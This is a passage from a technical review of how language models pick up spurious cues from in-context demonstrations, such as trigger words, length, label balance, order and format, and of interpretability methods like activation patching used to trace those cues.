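- **Model.** Davinci is much larger than any of Tang and colleagues' models and had different training data.
- **Prompt.** The two-rule test used 16 demonstrations instead of four, and Tang and colleagues found smaller drops in longer prompts.

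The label words make the contrast more surprising. "Positive" and "negative" suggest sentiment analysis, so they should have helped Tang and colleagues' models use the intended feature, but davinci's labels, "0" and "1", didn't indicate the task. Testing "water" and punctuation on the same model, with the same label words and number of demonstrations, would isolate the effect of the cue.

### Length as a cue

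Length had almost no effect on sentiment answers in Si and colleagues' test, but it can matter on other tasks. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. For each prompt, they took the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other. In SST2, the long examples averaged about 60 words and the short ones about 10, including the wording of the prompt.

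Schoch and Ji then divided the test texts into six equal groups by length and measured each class's accuracy in every group. If a model relies on length, accuracy should be higher on long texts for the class with long demonstrations, and higher on short texts for the other class. These opposite patterns are good evidence of reliance on length, because if long texts were simply harder, accuracy would fall in both classes. They also swapped which class had the long demonstrations and used random demonstrations as a baseline.

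On HANS, an inference dataset, and PAWS-X, a paraphrase dataset, accuracy was lower when a text's length did not resemble that of the demonstrations from its own class. The accuracies appear only in charts, with no summary measure of the bias, so the effect is hard to compare with that of a trigger. Both datasets are deliberately difficult, and a weak cue may have more influence when the model struggles with the intended feature. That would fit davinci's results, where the model followed length on only 1.6% of the sentiment inputs but on 62.2% of the questions about a passage.

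Schoch and Ji also varied the number of demonstrations from 2 to 32. The bias generally appeared at about eight demonstrations and grew as more were added. Tang and colleagues found the opposite with their planted sentence between two and eight demonstrations, possibly because "water" is visible in a single example, while a text is long or short only compared with others. The length bias grew even though adding demonstrations made the length difference smaller. In one dataset, the average for the long class fell from 446 words to 276, while the short class stayed at about 15.

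The difference in length does not have to be extreme. When Schoch and Ji drew demonstrations at random from the longest 75% of one class and the shortest 75% of the other, they still found a bias on HANS. They put the difference in average length at about 3 tokens, but their table gives only 1.6 or 2.3 words, depending on which class was longer. A user would be unlikely to notice such a small difference. However, HANS sentences are built from templates, so choosing demonstrations by length may also favour certain sentence structures, and the models could have learned those instead.

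Demonstrations can outweigh a length bias from fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which one class was long and the other short. When they then gave the model 16 demonstrations with the lengths reversed, its answers followed the pattern in the prompt.

### Subject matter as a cue

A cue can also be a concept that many different words express. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, tested concepts such as food, price and music in reviews. A biased prompt for GPT-3.5 might contain four positive reviews that mention food and four negative ones that do not. In a balanced prompt, half of the reviews in each group are positive and half are negative.

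Their measure, Bias@C, compares how mentioning the concept affects accuracy on each class. Let a₁ be accuracy on positive texts and a₀ accuracy on negative texts, with a further mark for texts that mention the concept (c) or do not (n). For two classes:

$$\text{Bias@C} = (a_{1,c} - a_{1,n}) - (a_{0,c} - a_{0,n})$$

Rearranging the terms connects this measure with the two-rule test:

$$\text{Bias@C} = 2 \times \left( \frac{a_{1,c} + a_{0,n}}{2} - \frac{a_{1,n} + a_{0,c}}{2} \right)$$

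The first fraction is the average accuracy on texts where "positive if it mentions food" gives the right label, and the second is the average accuracy on texts where it gives the wrong one. A model that always followed the concept would score 200 points, and one that ignored it would score 0.

GPT-3.5's Bias@C was much closer to 0. For comedy in film reviews, it was 3.70 points with the balanced prompt and 5.64 with the biased one, so the gap between the two average accuracies grew by only about 1 point. Across 12 concepts in four datasets, the biased prompt moved Bias@C in the expected direction for nine, and the average change over all 12 was 1.2 points in that direction. These figures may be too high, because the paper's text and results table differ on which of two "service" concepts had negative demonstrations. If the text is right, the count drops to seven and the average to 0.5 points.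 Zhou and colleagues averaged over three sets of demonstrations but do not report the spread, so some of these changes may be noise.

The balanced prompts are needed to tell whether a large score reflects a shortcut. For style in shoe reviews, Bias@C was 12.56 with the biased prompt and 11.58 with the balanced one, so most of that bias did not come from the correlation in the demonstrations.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on restaurant reviews in which every mention of food was positive, Bias@C rose from −0.71 to 14.94. With GPT-3.5 and a biased prompt, it rose from 0.66 to 3.24 for the same concept. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations are too few to link a concept strongly to a label, but four were enough for Tang and colleagues' triggers, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A concept spread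 over many different words may be harder to pick up than one repeated word. GPT-3.5 also did the intended task well, with about 95% accuracy on film reviews.

### Cues that fit only some demonstrations

In an ordinary prompt, a cue may match most of the labels but not all. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports a related test on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. Seven of the ten demonstrations fitted both the intended task and simple copying, and only three ruled out copying, but the model still reached 95% accuracy. A few clear demonstrations can therefore be enough for a model to follow the intended task, at least when it can already do that task well.

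Tong and colleagues compared prompts containing only ambiguous demonstrations with prompts containing only clear ones. Clear demonstrations led to higher accuracy on the intended task in both the 30-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter models. Because they measured only accuracy, a wrong answer does not show which other rule the model followed, if any.

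## Testing label words, label balance and format

The cues tested so far were in the input text, but the labels in a prompt can also mislead a model. For example, it may just repeat the last label in the toy prompt. Tests for this kind of cue keep the reviews the same and vary the label words, their balance and order, or the layout.

### Leaning towards a label

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three such biases in GPT-3 two years before the first trigger test. One is majority-label bias, a tendency to give answers that are frequent in the prompt. When the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 completed factual statements after four demonstrations, it repeated an answer from the demonstrations 50.2% of the time, although repeating was correct for only 24.7% of the statements. This bias can make one demonstration worse than none. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics,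 average accuracy fell from 36.0% without demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to the model repeating the only label in the prompt.

Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the same GPT-3 model answered "negative" almost 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the other three. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest over-reliance on late examples, although *Order Matters* (2025) attributes them to over-reliance on early ones.

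Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose label words that are frequent in its training text. GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both were equally common in the test data. Unlike the other two biases, this one doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so running the test without demonstrations will reveal it.

A model that strongly favours one label may still be able to do the task. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 misclassified many negative reviews because it gave "positive" a probability above 50%. With a cut-off of 68%, its accuracy would have been 94%. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the new review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no opinion. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) adds that the subject area of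 the text can bias a model towards a label. Testing with "N/A" does not detect this, so random words from the same kind of text are a useful second probe.

Following the label mix is sensible when new cases have the same mix, but it lowers accuracy when they don't. This is a danger in medicine, where a user may show equal numbers of healthy and sick patients to a model that will mostly be used on healthy ones. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text. With the number of demonstrations fixed, raising the share labelled malignant (for skin lesions) or positive for a collapsed lung (for chest X-rays) made the models give that answer more often. The relationship was mostly close to linear, and the two outliers were both X-ray prompts in which every label was positive.

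### The order of the demonstrations

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, changing only the order of four film reviews moved the accuracy of GPT-3 2.7B between 54.3% and 93.4%. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Most of the orders that led to low accuracy made a model predict one label far too often, so much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from a bias towards that label.

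Recency cannot fully explain the effect of demonstration order. If it did, prompts that end with two identical labels should do worse than the others in every model, but Lu and colleagues compared the six possible sequences of two positive and two negative labels and found no consistent ranking across models. Individual orderings of the demonstrations did not transfer between models either. One gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest, and the rankings for GPT-3 2.7B and 175B had a correlation of only 0.05.

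A model that seems stable on one task may still be sensitive to the order of demonstrations on another. Across different orders, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's results had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on SST-2, but 7.3 on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. A comparison of prompts with and without a trigger should therefore use the same order in both and be repeated over several orders, because a single order could hide a shortcut or create the appearance of one.

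### Random and wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels did surprisingly little harm, given this sensitivity to labels. They tested six language models on 26 datasets, using each model in two ways. The direct method computes the probability of each label given the text, as in the formula at the start of this report. The channel method computes the probability of the text given each label. Replacing the labels of the 16 demonstrations with random ones usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification.

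In a two-class task, about half of all random labels are right by chance, so making every label wrong is a harder test. This lowered the classification score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 10 points, but the model still did better than without demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

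Yoo and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that such averages hide large differences between tasks. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with all-wrong labels than with correct ones. To measure the effect across 17 datasets, they fitted a straight line to accuracy y as a function of the percentage s of correct labels:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

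The slope β₁ is how many percentage points accuracy falls for each additional 1% of labels that are wrong. It averaged 0.309 in the main set-up, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for hate speech.

For the comparison that Yoo and colleagues single out, Min and colleagues used the channel method, five datasets and an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Yoo and colleagues used the direct method, 17 datasets and accuracy. They also found that when the slope was below 0.1, the model was usually doing little better than chance. Correct labels can hardly improve performance when the model cannot do the task, so including such cases in the average makes labels look less important than they are.

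A second measure in the reply compares the benefit of correct labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy with random labels}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy without demonstrations}}$$

If the three accuracies were 80%, 75% and 60%, the ratio would be 5/20, or 0.25, so three-quarters of the improvement would remain with random labels. The ratio is unreliable when demonstrations barely help, because the denominator is close to zero.

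These experiments show how much a model relies on the list of possible answers. When Min and colleagues replaced the label words with random English words, models using the direct method scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the proper set. None of the experiments strictly tests a shortcut, because the intended rule no longer fits the demonstrations.

### When the subject matter overrides the labels

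Demonstrations can bias a model towards one answer even when their labels are correct and equally frequent. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-J classify news articles as world, sports, business or technology. They built four sets of demonstrations from the same dataset, with the same labels in the same order. Every article in the first set related to business, whatever its label; one was about an investment conference in Vietnam. The articles in the other three sets related to sports, world news and technology respectively.

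With the business set, GPT-J classified an article about a video game as business. With the sports set, it chose sports, and without demonstrations it chose world. The right answer was technology. The table shows the average probability of each label over 100 test articles, 25 from each class:

| Theme of the demonstrations | "Business" | "Sports" | "World" | "Technology" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 34% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
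| Sports | 28% | 30% | 22% | 18% |
| World news | 25% | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Technology | 27% | 25% | 17% | 28% |

Each theme raised the probability of its own label by 5 to 9 points over the average for the other three sets. The effect is modest and was measured in only one model. Each theme also had only one set of demonstrations, so other features of the articles may have contributed.

Jang and colleagues call the cause a "demonstration shortcut", which they define as relying on meanings the model learned in training instead of on the link the demonstrations show between inputs and labels. This is broader than the definition used here. A business theme appeared under all four labels, so no rule based on it fits the demonstrations. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of concept cues, by contrast, the subject coincided with one label.

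Neutral label words reduce this pull but also remove information. On 27 datasets, GPT-J's average F1 score was 0.48 with the ordinary label words and 0.40 with randomly assigned numbers. Numbers are better for testing whether a model is learning from the demonstrations, and Si and colleagues preferred them, but accuracy is likely to be lower even without a cue.

### Eight identical labels

Label imbalance is most extreme when every demonstration has the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested this on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, a model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and completes it with "dog" or "cat". All eight demonstrations have the label "cat", and the test inputs describe dogs. In the control, half the labels are "dog".

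| Model | All labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

Liu scored only the dog examples, because a model that always answers "cat" would get every cat right. Liu found a similar collapse when the labels were reversed.

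The controls were weak even though the Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B models that Liu checked scored 90% to 100% without demonstrations, so even a balanced prompt could lower their scores substantially. The large spreads suggest that the result depended heavily on the order of the examples, as in Lu and colleagues' tests. Liu also reports the drop for Pythia-1B on this task as 56, 64 or 80 points in different parts of the paper, so the collapse is much better established than its exact size.

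The same failure occurred when Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B judged sentiment, temperature and size. Accuracy with identical labels was below 15% in all 12 combinations of model and task. With four animals to choose from, accuracy fell from 78–92% to 0%. Pythia-1B still misclassified every dog when the number of demonstrations was doubled to 16.

Two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lost 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the plain prompt, but the results changed with the chat format that such models normally receive. Liu tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and showing whether the effect grows with size would require a closer comparison of models of different sizes within the same family.

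### Why the eighth label matters so much

Tests with a skewed label mix have found weaker effects. Some openly available models were about 90% robust to majority-label bias, and model size and fuller instructions both contributed. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, describes a 4-shot test on SST-2 that uses Cramér's V to measure how closely the predicted label follows the majority label. The value is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. The association was weaker in the larger and instruction-tuned models.

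These results need not conflict with Liu's. Qwen3-8B classified 86% of dogs correctly with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. Almost half of the total drop in accuracy came from changing the last label to "cat". A model could therefore seem fairly robust to a skewed mix of labels and still fail completely when every label is the same.

The last step both raises the majority from seven to eight and removes the word "dog" from the prompt's answers. When one "dog" label remains, its position also matters. In another test, a single dog example right before the new description raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the beginning of the prompt had no effect. The 42% average may therefore combine prompts that almost always worked with others that almost never did.

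Liu's four-animal task can be used to separate the effect of a missing label from the effect of a large majority. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", no single label dominated, but "dog" was missing. Pythia-1B then classified 1% of dogs correctly, compared with 78% when all four labels were present. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still got 44% and 46% right. Leaving out a label greatly lowers accuracy by itself, but it doesn't explain a fall to zero in Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-8B.

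### Is the constant answer a mistake?

Eight identical labels may be fair evidence that the user wants the same answer every time. How strong this objection is depends on the eight inputs, and Liu does not say clearly whether they all described cats.

Compare the constant rule C, "always answer cat", with the sorting rule S, "name the animal", and suppose that 5% of labels are errors under either rule. If a demonstration describes a cat, both rules predict "cat" equally well, so the odds between them do not change. If it describes a dog but has the label "cat", the constant rule explains it much better:

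$$\frac{p(\text{cat} \mid \text{dog description}, C)}{p(\text{cat} \mid \text{dog description}, S)} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

Four such demonstrations would multiply the odds of the constant rule by 19⁴, or about 130,000. A model that then answered "cat" to everything would have learned the rule the demonstrations support, and would be wrong only because the demonstrations were mislabeled.

If all eight inputs described cats, the labels were correct and fit both rules, naming the animal and always giving the same answer. The collapse would then be a shortcut in the strict sense, and a striking one, because the models usually named the right animal without any demonstrations. However, eight random draws from two equally common classes would all come from the same class only one time in 128, so a learner that also considers how the user chose the examples might reasonably doubt that the task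 is sorting, which gives the constant answer some support.

The paper's example prompts contain only descriptions and labels, so when all the labels are "cat", nothing indicates that "dog" is a possible answer. An instruction such as "answer dog or cat" would remove most of this ambiguity. Repeating the test with eight correctly labelled cats and this instruction would be a much clearer test of error.

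Liu answers the objection with nonsense labels. When all eight demonstrations had the label "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. Liu then drew the labels from five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), so there was no constant answer to learn. The models gave these five words a combined probability of 42% to 67% and gave the right word less than 0.2%. In Liu's view, a Bayesian learner should treat such varied labels as uninformative and return to the meaning of the description. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers.

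The result rules out the explanation that models merely copy a single repeated label, but it does not show that the inference is unreasonable. Eight nonsense answers give no information about which description goes with which word, but they are good evidence that the next answer will also be a nonsense word, and a Bayesian learner could reach the same conclusion.

The 0.2% figure also does not establish that the nonsense labels suppressed the right word. In the four-animal task, the right word had a probability of 0.2% or less even without demonstrations, because many other words could follow the description. It was still more probable than the other three animal names in about 80% to 95% of cases. A test for suppression would need to compare the probabilities of the animal names, such as "dog" and "cat", after nonsense demonstrations and check whether the right one is still the most probable.

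The test that left out "dog" is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of answers. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B gave the missing word average probabilities of 0.345 and 0.409, far more than a closed list would allow. The labels clearly have a strong influence on which answers a model considers, but it can still consider meaningful alternatives. Liu argues separately from the models' internal computations, where the right answer seems to be present before later layers override it.

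### A layout for the prompt or a layout for the label

A model can be sensitive to a prompt's format without using the format as a shortcut. Suppose a user writes "Review:" before every text, then changes it to "Input:" everywhere. If the answers change, the model is sensitive to format, but the word before the text cannot predict the label because it is the same for both classes. If positive reviews begin with "Review:" and negative ones with "Input:", the word does predict the label, and a model can use it instead of sentiment.

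*On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-context Learning* (2022) found that rewording the instruction changed 43% of the labels predicted by GPT-J and 50% of those predicted by GPT-Neo 2.7B, after a correction for label bias. Without the correction, the models seemed more stable, presumably because a model that nearly always gives the same label can't change its answer often. These figures count all changed answers, whether right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested layout more directly, using question-and-answer, conversation and web-page formats for SST-2. Some formats gave higher average accuracy, but accuracy still depended strongly on the choice of demonstrations in all of them.

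A format can also have the effect the user wants. When Liu's demonstrations used "very positive" and "very negative" as labels, the probability that an answer began with "very" rose from less than 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. But changing the punctuation between input and label did not weaken the effect of identical labels. Three Pythia models misclassified every dog in all five punctuation formats tested.

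When demonstrations follow a regular order, their position can predict the label. Liu arranged the demonstrations so that "cat" and "dog" alternated, ending with "dog". Every label in such a prompt can be correct, but the examples fit "continue the alternation" as well as "name the animal". In Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, accuracy was 72 to 81 points lower than with the same kind of examples in shuffled order. If Liu scored only dogs, as in the main tests, recency bias cannot explain the drop, because ending with "dog" should have raised accuracy. The models were probably continuing the alternation, in which the next label was "cat". Users who alternate their examples to keep a prompt balanced could easily create this shortcut. Marks beside the correct options, like the black squares in Chua and Evans's test, also predict the answer.

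A test for a layout shortcut should compare two prompts that contain the same mixture of layouts. In one, every positive review has layout A and every negative review layout B. In the other, the layouts are assigned at random. The tester then classifies new reviews of both classes in both layouts. Suppose that with the first prompt accuracy is 92% when layout and label match and 70% when they don't, while with the second it is 90% and 88%. The part due to the link between layout and label is

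$$(92 - 70) - (90 - 88) = 20 \text{ points}$$

A prompt with only one layout could not produce this result, however sensitive the model is to format.

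## Tracing a prediction to the cue that caused it

The tests described so far measure how much a known cue matters over many inputs. More often, a user starts with one wrong answer, such as "positive" for the hostile fifth review in the toy prompt, and has to find which part of the prompt produced it. The user can edit the prompt and compare the answers, which needs only the label probabilities. Examining the model's internal values can show where in the model the cue takes effect, but it needs access to those values and gives results that are harder to interpret.

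### Masking one word at a time

The simplest search removes one word, runs the prompt again and records the change. If P is the whole prompt, w a word in it and y the correct answer, the importance of w is

$$I(w) = p(y \mid P) - p(y \mid P \text{ without } w)$$

A negative score means that the right answer becomes more likely once the word is gone, which makes the word a suspect.

Tang and colleagues scored words in this way with code based on LIME, a 2016 method that explains single predictions by altering the input. On SST2, they compared the trigger's average score with those of the two highest-scoring other words, and found that the trigger strongly influenced predictions on the anti-shortcut test set. They sometimes call the scores "attention", but they computed them by masking words, not from the model's attention weights. They knew which word was the trigger and don't report a false-alarm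 rate, so their result is good evidence that a trigger can stand out, but weaker evidence that someone who didn't know the trigger would find it.

Scoring one word at a time can miss a cue that occurs more than once. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the fifth review:

| Edit to the toy prompt | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Delete "water" from the first demonstration | 74% |
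| Delete "water" from the last demonstration | 70% |
| Delete "water" from both demonstrations | 35% |
| Move "water" from the last demonstration to a negative one | 38% |
| Delete "water" from the new review | 30% |

Deleting one copy lowers the probability by 6 or 10 points, depending on the copy, but deleting both lowers it by 45 because either copy is nearly enough to sustain the shortcut. Deleting all copies of any repeated word together is therefore worthwhile after scoring single words.

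Moving one copy of "water" to a demonstration with the other label is a more specific test than deleting both copies. The word still appears twice but no longer predicts either label. If this lowers the probability about as much as deletion does, the link between word and label is the likely cause. Making the same edits with an unrelated word shows how much the answer changes when any word moves.

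### Searching for a cue nobody suspects

Masking words works poorly for cues such as length or punctuation style, and it helps little when the user does not have a particular cue in mind. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for unknown cues in text classifiers. GPT-4o reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data.

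The next step tests whether the classifier's errors follow the pattern, using examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. If an exclamation mark suggests "positive", the test uses negative reviews with an exclamation mark. Suppose the classifier labels 60 of 200 such reviews positive, but only 20 of 200 negative reviews without the mark. The error rates are 30% and 10%, and the 20-point gap is five times its standard error of 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

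Reviews with exclamation marks might still be harder for some other reason. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. They used the pattern's code to confirm the removal and a second language model to check the label. They counted a pattern as used only if removing it caused a statistically significant drop of more than 3 points in the probability of the associated label. In a human audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

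This extra check ruled out many patterns that had passed the error screen. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, all ten selected patterns passed the screen for two fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa, but only nine passed the rewriting check for BERT and six for RoBERTa. On IMDB film reviews, eight patterns built from words such as "excellent" passed the screen, but none passed the check. Reviewers use such words to express sentiment, so a screen based on errors alone can misclassify part of the intended feature as a shortcut.

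However, a cue that fails the check may still affect a model's predictions. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed for both models. Yet removing it lowered BERT's probability by an estimated 7.4 points, about as much as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed. The difference is that the test had only 27 text pairs for the failed pattern and 421 for negation words. When several patterns occurred together, the rewrites removed them all, so the estimates may overstate the effect of each one.

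Ravuru and Srivastava tested the whole procedure on fine-tuned classifiers, not on models that learn a task from a prompt. Adapting it to prompted models would require at least two changes. First, the candidate cues should come from the demonstrations, and the statistical filter can't narrow them down because a handful of demonstrations has many accidental patterns. Second, the user would need to repeat the error screen with another prompt in which the cue doesn't predict the label. If the 20-point gap for exclamation marks remains, the model already had that tendency without the demonstrations.

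### How a label reaches the answer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates those numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The model computes the next word from the numbers at the last token of the prompt, so demonstrations can influence the answer only through attention. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what the heads do, and Liu draws on three of them.

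*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. After the sequence "A B … A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. The toy prompt ends with the colon after "Label", and the same colon comes before all four labels in the demonstrations, so exact matching could copy any of them. To produce the shortcut, the heads would also have to attend more to demonstrations whose reviews end in "water", as the new review does. Matching based on similarity instead of identity could do this.

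In *Label Words Are Anchors* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues proposed that early layers gather information about each demonstration at its label word, and that later layers carry this information to the last token. The word "positive" after the first review could then hold information about both the reviewer's admiration and the presence of "water".

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied demonstrations with wrong labels. They found heads in late layers that copy the misleading label, and called them false induction heads. The effect was weaker when the labels were the unrelated letters "A" and "B".

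An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, so a copying head that spreads its attention over eight label words can make several of them more likely at once. This weakens Liu's argument that copying heads cannot explain the results with five different nonsense labels because there was no single word to copy.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests these ideas by intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a misleading prompt and on a control prompt, then runs the misleading prompt again with some internal values replaced by those from the control run. If the answer changes back, the replaced values carry information that matters for it. The recovery ratio measures how far the probability of the right answer returns to its control level:

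$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{misled}}}{P_{\text{control}} - P_{\text{misled}}}$$

Liu applied this to the collapse with eight identical labels in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Both prompts ended with the same description of a dog, but the misleading prompt labelled every demonstration "cat", while the control had balanced labels. Liu replaced the attention outputs at the last token in layers 7, 10 and 11 (counting from 0). The average probability of "dog" was 0.048 with the misleading prompt, 0.443 with the control and 0.431 after patching:

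$$\frac{0.431 - 0.048}{0.443 - 0.048} = \frac{0.383}{0.395} \approx 97\%$$

The paper reports 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 112%. This differs slightly from the result above, probably because Liu averaged the ratios for individual items, whereas the calculation above divides one average by another. Full recovery means only that the model does as well as it does with the control prompt, where "dog" still had a probability below one half.

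Recovery depends on the choice of layers. Liu tried all 560 combinations of three layers, and recovery averaged only 18%. Layers 7, 10 and 11 had the second-highest recovery, and layer 7 appeared in all ten of the best combinations. Recovery stayed near 100% in tests with the demonstrations in other orders, but the eight demonstrations came from the same pool each time, so this is evidence of stability across orders, not across examples.

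Four of the 128 attention heads were enough for 87.6% recovery. But when Liu switched off the heads that most directly favoured "cat", the error remained, and the model also did worse on the control prompt. Other heads evidently carry similar information, much as either copy of "water" in the invented table could sustain the shortcut.

Patching is also limited as an explanation because the values from the control run already favour "dog", so inserting them may simply insert the right answer. The experiment shows that attention in these layers can carry the decisive information to the last token, but it doesn't isolate a mechanism that exists only when the labels are misleading.

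The same method could trace the effect of a planted trigger word. Every demonstration would end in either "water" or "paper". In the misleading prompt, "water" would appear only in positive reviews, while in the control it would appear in one review of each class. If both words are single tokens, all other tokens keep the same positions in the two prompts. Patching the values at the label words would test whether they collect information about the trigger, and patching the last token would show which layers use that information.

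### A right answer that disappears

Liu also used the logit lens, which converts the values in a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Llama-3.2-1B, "dog" was more probable than "cat" for nearly all dog descriptions at layers 9 to 11, even when every demonstration had the label "cat". By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and later layers override it.

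Two details make this conclusion less certain. First, accuracy also fell with the control prompt, from about 100% to 49%, so roughly half of the loss occurs even when the labels are balanced. Second, Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. If the middle layers leaned towards "dog" whatever the description, the lens would show the same 100%. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats with the same prompts would settle this. Even then, reading the correct answer from the middle layers would not show that the model would otherwise have given it.

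Patching supports a role for the late layers in Llama, although the effect is more spread out across layers than in Pythia. Patching the best three layers recovered 41.9% of the gap, and patching the best five recovered 89.2%. Liu also reports 100% recovery after patching all 16 layers, but this adds no evidence. The last token is the same in both prompts, so replacing every attention output at that position reproduces the control run exactly.

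### Late neurons in Qwen3-4B

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for single neurons, which are individual values inside the feed-forward networks. The demonstrations all followed a false rule, such as a made-up law of mechanics, but the final question required the true answer. This setup is closer to the wrong-label case than to a strict shortcut, but the method would work for either.

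Li and colleagues ran the base model of Qwen3-4B with and without the demonstrations. In the last 12 of its 36 layers, they looked for neurons whose activity rose when the demonstrations were present and whose output favoured the false answer. The strongest candidates were in the last three layers. They then tested these neurons on 209 rules they had not used in the search, by replacing each neuron's value with its value from the run without demonstrations.

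The outcome was the change in the logit margin between the true and false answers. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Replacing 5, 20 and 50 neurons shifted the margin towards the true answer by 0.024, 0.047 and 0.069. Replacing random neurons from the same layers had effects closer to zero, between −0.020 and 0.012 in all comparisons.

These changes are very small. A shift of 0.069 multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by e^0.069, or about 1.07. If the two answers started out equally likely, the true answer's share would rise from 50% to 51.7%. Li and colleagues do not report how far the demonstrations had moved the margin in total, so there is no recovery ratio to compare with Liu's.

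In the search, the top neuron's estimated direct contribution to the false answer was 1.03, more than ten times that of either of the next two, but replacing it together with four others moved the margin by only 0.024. This may be because the estimate leaves out the model's final rescaling step, or because other neurons compensate for the change. Such scores can help identify neurons to test, but they don't measure the neurons' effects.

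Li and colleagues describe a "partially concentrated" late pathway but do not claim that these neurons alone represent the false rule. Their results are compatible with Liu's, because patching the feed-forward networks in Pythia-1B also had little effect, recovering 6% at layer 7 and nothing at layer 11. The evidence for attention as the main route is stronger, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

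### Bayesian inference as an explanation

Knowing which layers carry a cue does not explain why a model would follow it. In the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, a model infers a hidden concept from the prompt and answers accordingly. For a prompt P, a new input x and possible rules r, a simplified version is

$$p(y \mid P, x) = \sum_r p(y \mid x, r)\, p(r \mid P)$$

In the toy prompt, the sentiment rule and the "water" rule each keep their prior weight. Suppose the weights are 20% for the sentiment rule and 80% for the "water" rule, and each rule has a 5% error rate. The probability of "positive" for the fifth review is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%. If we move one "water" to a negative review, the "water" rule gets two of the four demonstrations wrong, and the probability falls to about 6%. The account therefore explains why an ambiguous prompt can mislead a model and why a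 few clear demonstrations can correct it.

Liu considers the results with identical labels inconsistent with this account. As described earlier, though, a Bayesian learner could also expect another nonsense word, which weakens the argument from nonsense labels. Liu's other main argument, based on the model's layers, is that no Bayesian learner would compute the right answer and then discard it in the same pass.

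That does not follow, because the equation describes how the final answer depends on the prompt, not the order of the calculations. A model that averages over several rules may well compute what each rule predicts before weighting the predictions. An animal name in the middle layers and a constant "cat" at the end would fit a model that applies the weights late. Liu elsewhere accepts Bayesian inference as a description at a more abstract level, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of inconsistency.

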